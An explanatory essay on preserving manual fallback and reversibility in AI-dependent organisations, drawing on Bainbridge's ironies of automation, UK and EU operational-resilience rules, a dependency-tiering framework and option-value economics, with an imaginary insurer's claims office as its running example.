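# Preserving manual fallback capacity and reversibility in AI-dependent systems

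## What manual fallback and reversibility mean

Manual fallback is a way for people to keep a service running, perhaps at a lower level, without the AI that normally does the work. Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo an action, a software release or a decision to adopt AI. Both matter to any organisation that may have to stop using an AI system it relies on because the system fails, a supplier or regulator withdraws it, or it turns out to do harm. An organisation can have one without the other. For example, a hospital may be able to switch off a diagnostic tool in a minute but have too few radiologists to read that day's scans.

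An imaginary insurer's office receives 1,000 claims a day. An AI system compares each claim with the policy and decides most claims on its own. A small staff handles the claims that the system passes on and reviews a sample of the rest. Some years ago, a much larger staff decided every claim.

### Fallback, rollback and degraded mode

Stopping an automated system is often easier than doing its work once it has stopped. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists several devices that engineers already use to stop systems safely, including fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which halt operations at a preset danger level. These devices limit the damage, but they don't do the stopped system's work, such as deciding insurance claims. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983)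 recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Processes that must keep running are harder to deal with, and the paper gives the example of an aircraft in flight. An insurer can stop processing claims for an afternoon but not for a month.

Rollback means returning a system either to an earlier working version or to the process it replaced. If a weekend update introduced the fault, engineers can reinstall Friday's version, and the claims staff may never notice. If every version has the fault, or the supplier has gone bankrupt, the only option left is the old process, which needs people to run it.

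A degraded mode is a planned state in which a service runs with less speed, volume or quality than normal. If the office's remaining staff can decide 300 claims a day by hand, another 700 pile up each day the AI is unavailable. In its plan, the office sets out which 300 to handle first (for example, a family with no roof before a driver with a cracked windscreen) and which small claims to pay with only a light check. Without a plan, the office has the same shortfall and serves whoever complains most.

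Some work happens too fast for people to do manually. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds. It accepts full automation there, provided that designers build in safety limits and fallback mechanisms. Bainbridge was stricter about failures that unfold in seconds. She wrote that nobody should build a process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

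### What can be undone, and for how long

People use the word "reversible" for things of very different scales. The smallest is a single action, such as a payment or a refusal letter. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing systems so that actions that change something in the world can be undone. Undoing an action gets harder with time. An insurer that wrongly refuses a car repair claim can correct the mistake the same afternoon with an apology, but six months later the claimant may have sold the car or borrowed money for the repair.

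The next larger change to reverse is a software release. Engineers keep the previous version and restore it if the new one malfunctions. This gets harder once the new version has written records in a format the old one cannot read, other programs rely on its output, or the supplier retires the old model. Restoring the software also doesn't undo what the faulty version did in the meantime. If it made bad decisions for ten working days, the office would have up to 10,000 claims to review again.

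Reversing an organisation's adoption of AI is a much larger task. In the first month, the insurer's claims office can go back by telling its staff to work as they did before. After three years, many of them have left, and some of the newer staff have never handled a claim from start to finish. The files contain the data fields the AI needs but not the notes a person would want. The contractor that used to take the overflow has closed. Nobody at the insurer decided to give up the ability to return to manual work. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which people lose the skill to take over, cannot do so when the automation fails, and end up depending on it more.

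Electrification suggests why this is so hard to avoid. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the work of Paul David, who found that productivity gains from electric power took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from switching to electricity until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to show that adoption is slow, but it also bears on reversibility, because the changes that produced the gains were the hardest to reverse. An office that adds AI to its old process without redesigning it can easily remove the AI, but probably gains little from using it.

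At the largest scale, a whole sector depends on AI. An insurer in difficulty can hire claims handlers from its competitors, but if every insurer has automated, there is nobody to hire, and colleges may have stopped teaching the trade. The insurers may also all need people in the same week. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit a flaw in it across all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

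### Bainbridge's argument

When staff leave, those who stay may also lose the ability to do the work manually. Bainbridge explained how this happens, mainly in industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She began with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

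Taking over from an automated system requires skills that operators used to maintain through routine work. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a plant may now control it like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, because people recall readily what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching cannot replace this. An operator who only monitors also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

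Operators have to take over when something is already wrong. Conditions are unusual, the remedy probably is too, and time is short. They therefore need more skill than average, but automation has left them with less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Careful monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge pointed to experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay focused on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Plant owners also ask operators to judge the decisions of a machine that was installed because it decides better than they do. The damage appears late because former manual operators supervised the first automated plants, which were "riding on their skills". Bainbridge saw no reason to expect later generations of operators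 to have those skills.

Her paper is short and reasons from other people's studies. Some of it is specific to its setting, since fine muscular timing doesn't matter when settling an insurance claim, but her points about knowledge carry over better. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies after technology had become faster and more reliable, although it drew on published cases and could not determine how common the ironies were. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents and adds that users may never form the basic skills. Researchers have also begun to measure such losses, for instance in doctors.

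Unlike process plant operators, staff at the claims office still decide difficult claims every day, so they stay in practice at those. But recruits no longer get the easy claims they used to learn on, and staff are no longer used to handling claims in large numbers.

### Checking the work and doing the work

Human review of AI output, a common answer to Bainbridge, may be worth less than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a rule requires human approval of every AI decision, people will usually approve without real scrutiny, or the rule will lose out to a cheaper and less safe arrangement. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes researchers and teachers taking on the same passive role as the volume of AI output grows.

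Even conscientious reviewers who catch nearly every error may be relying on another automated tool, in which case their record is little guide to what they could catch alone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an organisation that pays for human skill and also uses an automated checker. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors each additional unit of human skill removes while the checker is running, so an organisation that weighs costs against errors buys less skill. In the paper's worked example, moving from the least to the most informative checker raises the share of errors caught in normal running from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. When the checker first fails, the organisation with the better checker catches 21.5 per cent of errors, while the one with the worse checker catches 75 per cent. The gap narrows to 6 percentage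 points within ten periods because the rebuilding of human skill starts at once.

The figures depend on assumed costs and an assumed rate of forgetting, so they show that the effect can occur but not how large it would be in any real office. Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so a small reserve is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain people does not count as a reserve. If new training takes four periods to take effect and a tenth of existing skill is lost each period, an organisation that needs 1 unit of skill throughout must start with 1.372 units (1 divided by 0.9 three times).

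Someone who can spot errors unaided may still be unable to produce the work. Gan and Gan draw on a distinction between execution, making a first version, and evaluation, judging whether that version is right. A reviewer in the claims office may be excellent at spotting a bad decision letter, but with the AI off, someone has to open the claim, find the policy, ring the garage and settle on a figure before there is a letter to review. Job titles tend to obscure this difference. Sharma and Pursiainen separate a supervisor, who lets the AI run and can reclaim control, from a gatekeeper, whose approval the system needs before it acts. A gatekeeper can do some good merely by refusing, but a supervisor who reclaims control has to know what to do next.

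### Three occasions for fallback

An outage is the most obvious reason to use manual fallback. The AI stops responding, everyone notices, and the office has to switch to manual work at a time it can't choose. Most outages are temporary, so the fallback has to start quickly but usually doesn't need to last long.

Silent degradation is a failure in which a system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. Bainbridge described a version of it in process plants, where automatic control compensates for a developing fault and so hides the trend until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A sepsis prediction tool from the health-records company Epic failed in a similar way, though its fault was there from the start. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, it looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and flooded physicians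 with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it used information that it would not have in time on a ward. With failures like this, somebody must notice that the answers are wrong before anyone will use the fallback. People therefore need the skill that the AI displaced both to detect the fault and to do the work, and they also have many past decisions to reopen.

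In a deliberate withdrawal, the AI may still work, but a regulator bans it, a supplier discontinues it, or the organisation decides that it does more harm than good. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because its licence was revoked. Its passengers could turn to human drivers, who were still plentiful. Unlike an outage, a withdrawal may come with months of notice, but it may also be permanent, and staff can't make up for the missing system by working late for a year as they could for a week.

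### The case for resilience, and the objection from fast progress

Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main answer to catastrophic AI risk. They take the term from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it at its simplest as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". Risk analysis and precaution require someone to identify the danger before release, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is rarely possible with AI. Liability applies only after harm has occurred, and often fails because causation is hard to prove. Resilience means acting beforehand to limit harm that nobody can yet specify. Manual fallback fits this definition, although their own proposals focus more on early warning systems, incident reporting, stronger technical defences and competition among AI suppliers. They reject restricting powerful AI to a few actors because they think this would be unenforceable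 and create single points of failure. They also say that governments already underinvest in protection against disasters such as pandemics.

This view rests on the claim that harm and benefit arise when people use AI, and that use spreads only as fast as habits, organisations and laws change. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, yet only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. The survey is now more than two years old, but Lee Vinsel (2026) still reads the trend their way in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finding that people are taking up the technology "in the most normal way imaginable".

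The objection is that fast progress may not leave enough time to recover. Noticing a harm, agreeing to act on it, and hiring and training people can easily take a year or more. The essay concedes that regulation would be harder if adoption were too fast for regulators to step in. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems take over the research that makes AI better.

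Current forecasts suggest that possibility is close. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team working without AI. Their evidence includes an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, mostly because of AI. On the same day Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, wrote that resilience "must become central" and that people and organisations will still set the pace of change. They now test directly for self-improvement, and in their first trials expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading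 AI agents produced.

The two camps disagree about less than it seems. As the guide states explicitly, the case for resilience does not depend on slow AI progress. It depends on the later steps staying slow enough for organisations to notice harm while they still have people who can do the work, and on the harm leaving something to recover. The objection depends on more than a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027, because speeding up AI research does not by itself replace the staff of a claims office. The new capability would also have to reach consequential work within months or cause a disaster too large to recover from.

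The first of those is easier to imagine in organisations that already use AI. Slow adoption protects organisations that have yet to adopt. The claims office has already redesigned its forms and let its people go, so little would slow the change if its supplier replaced the model with a far stronger one overnight. It would then be too late to retrain people, and the office would have only the skills it had kept, which would help only with work people can still do. If the stronger model started pricing risks that no human could, the office would have no manual process for that part of the business, and would have to stop offering it if it went back to manual work.

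## Deciding which AI uses need a fallback

An organisation that keeps enough staff to replace all its AI systems gives up much of what it saved by adopting them, so it has to choose which uses need a fallback. Financial regulation offers a method, because banks and insurers must show that they can keep serving customers when a computer system or supplier fails. The firm lists its important services, traces the AI that each one depends on, and decides how much disruption to each service is tolerable. It then rates each dependency by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it.

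### Listing services and tracing the AI behind them

The list consists of services rather than software. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) sets out what the regulator expects of banks and insurers. A service delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm, so paying for a flooded kitchen counts as a service but home insurance, which is a line of business, does not. A service is important if disruption to it could threaten the firm's soundness, the protection of policyholders or, for some firms, the stability of the UK financial system. The regulator expects a fairly short list, which the board approves and the firm reviews at least once a year.

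Internal functions such as payroll stay off the list, but some return at the next step, when the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service. In the regulator's example, a trade cannot go ahead until the risk management department clears it, so the firm has to make the clearance as resilient as the trading. Payments may depend in the same way on an AI tool that looks like a back-office convenience.

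AI is easy to miss in this exercise. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that a supplier may build it into a product, or a project team into a workflow, without anyone entering it in the firm's register. A June 2026 consultation report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, adds that employees adopt AI tools without permission and suppliers change the model inside a product without adequate notice. The firm therefore has to question its staff and suppliers as well as read its contracts. An earlier Financial Stability Board report cites UK surveys in which third parties supplied 33 per cent of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The register should also name the company behind each model, since several minor uses may stop together if they depend on the same company.

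### Setting a tolerance

An impact tolerance is the longest or largest disruption to a service that its operator has decided it can accept. The Prudential Regulation Authority tells firms to assume that the disruption has happened and to ignore its cause and likelihood. A firm might start by judging the damage from a one-day outage, then consider longer outages until any more time would put policyholders or the firm itself at risk. The tolerance must include a length of time and hold at peak times. The firm must also consider adding a volume, such as a minimum share of normal capacity.

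The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025) gives insurers a scale for judging the damage. On this scale, inconvenience is short-lived and costs the customer nothing, while harm includes financial trouble and long disruption, both of which the firm can still fix. An insurer can combine the scale with the percentage of customers affected.

Suppose the imaginary claims office decides that nobody should wait more than ten working days for a decision. If it had no manual capacity, it would reach that limit ten days into an AI outage. But its staff can decide 300 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day. If they work in order of arrival, the oldest undecided claim ages by 0.7 of a day for each day of the outage, and the office reaches the limit after just over 14 days. If 50 of the daily claims are urgent and staff take those first, the other claims reach the limit after about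 13 and a half days, less than a day sooner.

This plan would fail in a storm that brought 4,000 claims a day, 600 of them urgent, because the staff could not keep up with even the urgent ones. An office that sets its tolerance by an average week therefore lacks an adequate fallback during a storm, when its customers need it most.

### When the service runs but the answers get worse

A limit on downtime does not catch silent degradation. Shelby gives the example of a lender whose credit-scoring model is used on a new kind of customer. The model's decisions get steadily worse, but the lender stays within its downtime limit because the service never goes down. Shelby therefore wants firms to set a tolerance for correctness as well, defining in advance how wrong a working model must be before they treat it as failed.

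Existing rules partly cover this. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" as outside its tolerance. It adds that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it, though its example is unreliable data rather than a model that has drifted. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) directs supervisors to write testing standards that cover a fall in quality to an unacceptable level. Neither text gives a figure for acceptable accuracy, so each firm has to choose its own.

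An accuracy threshold lets staff switch to the fallback without first arguing about whether the AI is still good enough, but they also need a way to measure accuracy. In the claims office, staff could decide 50 randomly chosen claims a day without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI normally gets 2 per cent of claims wrong and the office regards 5 per cent as failure, a single day's sample would contain about one error normally and two or three after a failure, which is too small a difference to act on. Over a five-day week, the office would expect 5 errors normally and 12.5 after a failure. If it switches to manual work at ten errors, it has about a four in five chance of catching the failure in the first full week, with false alarms in about 3 weeks out of 100.

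By the end of that week, an AI system that decides 800 claims a day would have got about 200 wrong, 120 more than usual. The tolerance has to allow for these errors because they happen before anyone can know about them. A larger sample would reveal the fault sooner but would require more people who can decide a claim unaided.

Shelby also recommends running test cases with known answers through the system. These could show within minutes that a supplier has changed the model without notice. The office needs both checks because the test cases stay the same and so would not reveal a change in the claims themselves.

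### Rating each dependency

Shelby's framework, published in July 2026, has five steps. A firm maps its AI dependencies, rates them, extends its tolerances to cover wrong answers, provides fallbacks and rehearses them, and manages its reliance on each provider. The rating has two parts. Criticality is how much damage the loss of the AI component would do to an important service. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without that component, and Shelby divides it into three classes:

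| | Substitutable: the firm can adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time | Degradable: the firm can return to a reduced or non-AI process within its tolerance | Irreducible: the firm has no workable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High criticality** | Tier 2: set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse | Tier 2: the same treatment | Tier 1: tell the board, plan an exit, and try to create an alternative |
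| **Low criticality** | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | No tier described | Tier 3: contain it, and watch for its use in critical services |

The empty cell matters little, since a firm can treat a minor use that people can do without as Tier 4. Tier 2 is a bigger problem because it combines two kinds of protection. Replacing one supplier's model with another's may take weeks, which is too slow for a service with a tolerance of one day. A second model also doesn't help if a regulator has banned AI from making the decision. For each Tier 2 use, the firm should record how long the switch takes and which of the three occasions for fallback (outage, silent degradation and withdrawal) it covers.

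Shelby says a documented fallback "is not a control" unless the firm has provided the people and equipment for it. Human oversight counts as an alternative only if the firm has staffed the manual process, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional" and the dependency is irreducible, whatever the register records. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank's customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because a staffed contact centre could absorb its work. Each round of cuts at the contact centre moves the assistant closer to Tier 1, even though the AI has not changed.

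Shelby illustrates the proposed framework with three stylised cases rather than results from working firms. Both ratings depend on judgement, and managers who want to cut staff have a reason to call a dependency degradable. Supervisors might not correct such ratings. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily AI services could be replaced.

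### Resilience rules and trustworthiness rules

UK and EU financial resilience rules already apply to AI. UK firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios, and the EU's DORA has applied since January 2025. In December 2025 the German regulator BaFin issued non-binding guidance that treats AI as a computer system under DORA. Firms must therefore include AI in their inventories, continuity tests and exit plans, as PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* explains.

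The UK rules focus on the result, requiring a firm to choose its tolerance and stay within it whether or not it uses outside suppliers. The European Union's DORA prescribes more of the method. It requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical functions. These strategies must cover a supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of its service, and the firm must be able to move the work to another provider or bring it back in-house. Under either regime, a firm can comply without a manual process if a second automated one would keep the service running.

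Other rules and standards concern whether an AI system is trustworthy. They include the EU AI Act, the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Assessors using them look at a system's accuracy, fairness, documentation and oversight, whereas resilience assessors look at what happens to the service when the system is no longer available. Shelby argues that an AI system can do well on every measure of trustworthiness even when an important service depends on it entirely and has no rehearsed way to continue without it. Conversely, a firm could have an excellent fallback for a system that treats customers unfairly.

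In many firms, a model-risk committee handles trustworthiness and an operations team handles resilience, and Shelby writes that they rarely share a register. But if the committee measures drift in a model, the operations team needs to know, because it may have to start the fallback.

### The claims office, use by use

Suppose that the claims office finds five uses of AI when it draws up its map. It might rate them like this:

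| AI use | If it stops | Alternative | Rating | Fallback needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking emergency reports | A family may have nowhere to sleep that night | Staff answer the phones | High, degradable | Within an hour |
| Deciding claims | Urgent claimants go without money, and a backlog grows | Staff decide 300 a day | High, degradable | Within a day |
| Screening payments for fraud | The office cannot release payments | Simple written rules, with staff checking large payments | High, degradable if the office maintains the rules | Within a day |
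| Summarising long files | Staff read more slowly | Staff read the file | Low, degradable | None |
| Forecasting next month's claims | The staff rota is less exact | Last year's figures | Low, degradable | None |

The deadlines in the last column are shorter than the tolerances because staff need time to do the work once the fallback starts. If the office has four hours to find an emergency claimant a hotel room, it cannot spend three of them noticing the fault and calling in staff. Fraud screening has the same deadline as deciding claims because the office cannot make a payment without it.

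The office should still occasionally review the two uses that have no fallback. If claims handlers start deciding claims from the summaries without opening the original files, the summarising tool has become part of deciding claims, and the office should rate it again.

### When no manual version could keep up

Some AI uses involve more work than any realistic number of people could do by hand. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank whose AI monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. At one signal a second, checking them all would take nearly 2,800 people working eight hours without a break. The bank has also built an AI agent that proposes new fraud-detection rules for its analysts to approve. If the agent stopped, the approved rules could stay in force and the analysts could write new ones, though more slowly. The bank has no manual fallback for the monitoring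 but probably has one for the rule-writing, and a register that listed both as "fraud AI" would hide this difference.

The same report describes an insurer that eliminated about 400,000 manual processing steps in 2025. If each step takes ten minutes, about 40 full-time staff could do that work again. A preliminary underwriting assessment, which used to take the insurer one to three days, now takes about 45 seconds. The insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month, and if the faster service attracts many more, the whole old team could return and still fall behind. Firms should therefore compare manual capacity with present demand, not with the demand the old process met.

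An organisation in this position can limit its adoption of AI, keep a second system, plan an exit or accept the risk openly. Limiting adoption means growing no faster than the fallback allows. The claims office, for example, could stop taking on new policies once its staff could no longer handle the urgent claims by hand. This protects customers best, but the insurer gives up business every day to guard against a failure that may never happen. Limits are also far easier to set before an organisation adopts AI than afterwards.

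A second system might be another supplier's model, a model that the firm runs on its own computers, or a set of fixed rules. Firms can rarely build a leading model themselves. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often have to use a big supplier's generative AI model or go without, although models with downloadable weights reduce this dependence. Fixed rules catch less fraud than AI does, but they can run at full volume and could still be used if AI were banned. In another of Shelby's cases, a firm that has replaced its transaction-monitoring rules with a machine-learning model is in Tier 1 if it has scrapped the rules, and could move to Tier 2 by maintaining a set. Such rules have to be kept up to date, and Noam, in *Into the next generation of digital protection*, warns that duplicate systems and suppliers are costly and still leave substantial risk.

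An exit plan helps when a supplier gives notice before withdrawing a service. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves elsewhere. An exit plan is little use in a sudden outage, so a firm with no other protection has in effect accepted that risk.

Accepting the risk can be reasonable. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to test scenarios in which they would exceed their tolerances, and boards to judge whether that is acceptable and explain their reasoning to supervisors. It also acknowledges that rapid technological change may leave a firm outside its tolerance for a time. But other people may bear the loss. Noam argues that companies that do not pay for the wider damage from a failure will invest too little in preventing it, and that nobody will insure a risk whose size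 and probability are unknown. A board can therefore justify accepting a risk more easily when its own firm would bear the loss. The insurer can reasonably decide to use crude fraud rules for a week and pay some dishonest claims, but it cannot justify leaving a family without a roof for that week on the same grounds.

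## What the ability to go back is worth

Before a board accepts the risk of having no fallback, it needs some idea of what a fallback would be worth. An organisation might pay for one for two reasons. First, it may discover that adopting the AI was a mistake and want its old process back for good. The value of keeping that choice open until more is known is called option value. Second, the AI may be a sound choice but occasionally stop working, so that people have to do its work until it recovers. Standby capacity for those outages is a kind of insurance.

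An organisation needs more people to return to manual work for good than to cover an outage. The option value of a permanent return also shrinks as the organisation learns how well the AI works, because an option it will never use is not worth keeping. Outages, however, can happen for as long as it uses the AI. An insurer that confuses these two reasons for keeping staff may dismiss its claims staff once it is satisfied with the AI, and then have nobody to answer the phones when the AI goes down.

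### A five-year example

Suppose the insurer plans to use an AI claims system for five years. With probability 0.8, the system is better than the manual process and gains the insurer 10 a year. With probability 0.2, it makes expensive mistakes and costs the insurer 25 a year. The insurer finds out which after one year. For simplicity, money in year five counts as much as money today.

Until the insurer knows whether the AI is harmful, it can expect to gain 3 a year (0.8 × 10 minus 0.2 × 25). If it scraps the manual process at the start, it must keep the AI either way and can expect 15 over five years. If it keeps the manual process, it can expect 3 in the first year and 8 in each of the other four, because it would stop using a harmful system and lose nothing more. That makes 35, so being able to go back is worth 20. Multiplying the 0.2 chance of harm by the 100 that the insurer would otherwise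 lose in years two to five gives the same figure.

| Situation | Scrapping the manual process yields | Keeping it yields | The way back is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| The insurer could rebuild the process for 60 | 23 | 35 | 12 |
| The chance of harm is 2 per cent, with no rebuilding | 46.5 | 48.5 | 2 |
| The truth comes out only after year three, with no rebuilding | 15 | 25 | 10 |

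The last column shows the most the insurer should pay to keep the manual process. In the basic case it has to pay for only one year, because after that it either goes back to manual work or knows that it never will.

If the insurer could rebuild the process for 60, it would do so rather than lose 100, so keeping the process would save it 60 with probability 0.2, an expected saving of 12. But this assumes that rebuilding is immediate. If it took a year, the insurer would lose another 25 in the meantime, and the ability to go back would be worth 17. A plan to hire and retrain later is therefore a weaker substitute for keeping the process than the cost of rebuilding suggests.

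If the chance of harm is 2 per cent, option value hardly justifies keeping any fallback capacity. An insurer this confident in its AI may still need standby staff, but it would have to justify them by the risk of outages.

### The irreversibility effect

Economists first worked out this reasoning for wild land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a site when nobody could undo the building, its future benefits were uncertain, and time would bring more information. The usual cost-benefit method replaces each uncertain benefit with its average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits to having done this too, and shows what it leaves out. Someone who has kept the choice open can pick the better course after learning the facts, and the average of the best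 choices is never less than the best choice on average:

Quasi-option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over what might turn out to be true, and both courses of action are valued from the second period onwards. For the insurer, scrapping the manual process is like building on the land. If it waits a year and learns the truth without using the AI, it can expect 32 from the remaining four years (0.8 × 40). If it had to decide on averages alone, it could expect only 12 (4 × 3). The difference is 20, the same as the value of being able to go back. The irreversibility effect is the general result that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for holding off on irreversible actions.

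An irreversible step can still be the right choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a critic who had confused this value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of waiting, which can be. By waiting, the insurer gives up an expected gain of 3 in the first year, but is still 17 better off than if it scrapped the process at once. If the chance of harm were below about 7 per cent, the gain lost by waiting would exceed the value of the information, and the insurer should scrap the process at once, even with no way to restore it.

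Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300 after costs. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would be worth more than the freedom to wait.

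Pindyck counts hiring and training workers among the investments that a firm cannot fully recover, which makes going back costly too. He also discusses hysteresis, where an effect outlasts its cause. This could happen to the insurer if rebuilding its manual process cost 60. With four years left, it would keep an AI that lost up to 15 a year rather than pay to go back.

Fisher argues that the environmental and business theories measure the same thing. The OECD's chapter on cost-benefit analysis, *Quasi-option value*, cites a later proof that the two are distinct but related. With the insurer's figures, Arrow and Fisher's environmental measure gives 20, while Dixit and Pindyck's business measure gives 17 because it deducts the year's lost gain.

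The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to the amount developed. Deciding how many staff to keep doesn't fit these cases neatly, and several economists argued that the effect often fails there. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that these critics mistook sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that real exceptions are rare. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, identifies one exception, which arises when people are very unwilling to trade a worse year now for a better one later.

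There is little evidence on how large option value is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica where option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost people put on committing a year early was more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement. That survey had only 158 respondents, and neither study concerns a firm giving up a working process.

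### Finding out too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes option value harder to realize. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The last row of the table shows what happens if the insurer takes three years instead of one to learn whether the AI is doing harm. The ability to go back is then worth 10 instead of 20, because fewer years remain in which to use it. Maintaining the manual process until then, at 4 a year, costs 12 instead of 4, which is more than the fallback is worth. Faster detection of harm therefore raises the value of a fallback and cuts its cost. An insurer might do better to spend its next pound on checking a sample of AI decisions than on more standby staff.

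Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same problem for a whole economy. A new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. A planner acting for society should move a sector to the new technology only when

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

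where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which an existing danger would come to light, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls, and the planner lets in more sectors, starting with those where a disaster would do least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up once the planner is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

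In the worked example, the initial probability of danger is 20 per cent, a danger takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption on the best path takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster improvement slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. Where possible damage is small compared with output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

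These durations depend heavily on η. If one sector in ten could not switch back, instead of one in two, the same formula would give full adoption after about 22 and 34 years. If every sector could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better than the old one. A reliable ability to switch back can therefore justify adopting AI sooner.

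Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution with their conclusions because nobody knows the parameters' true values. Their model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however little it uses the technology, so the planner can learn just by waiting.

### What waiting costs

An insurer that waits can learn from other insurers' mistakes, published research and tests on old claims. But some faults appear only once a system is in use, for example when fraudsters work out which phrases get a claim paid. Unlike Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans (2024) assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that wider adoption makes discovering a harm more likely. If society can reverse the adoption, learning is then a reason to adopt faster. If it cannot, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious but can persuade a pessimist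 to try some AI.

In the five-year example, suppose the insurer can learn whether the AI is harmful only by using it, and that keeping the manual process costs nothing. The insurer should then try the AI if the chance of harm is below 67 per cent. If it could not go back, it should adopt the AI only if the chance is below 29 per cent. Between those figures, a trial is worthwhile only because the insurer can return to the manual process.

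If the insurer would learn how well the system works even without adopting it, it could wait instead of paying to keep the manual process. Waiting a year yields 32 and adopting with the option to go back yields 35, so the insurer should pay at most 3 to keep the manual process, rather than 20. A firm that can learn from others at little expense has less reason to pay for its own way back, although firms cannot all do this at once.

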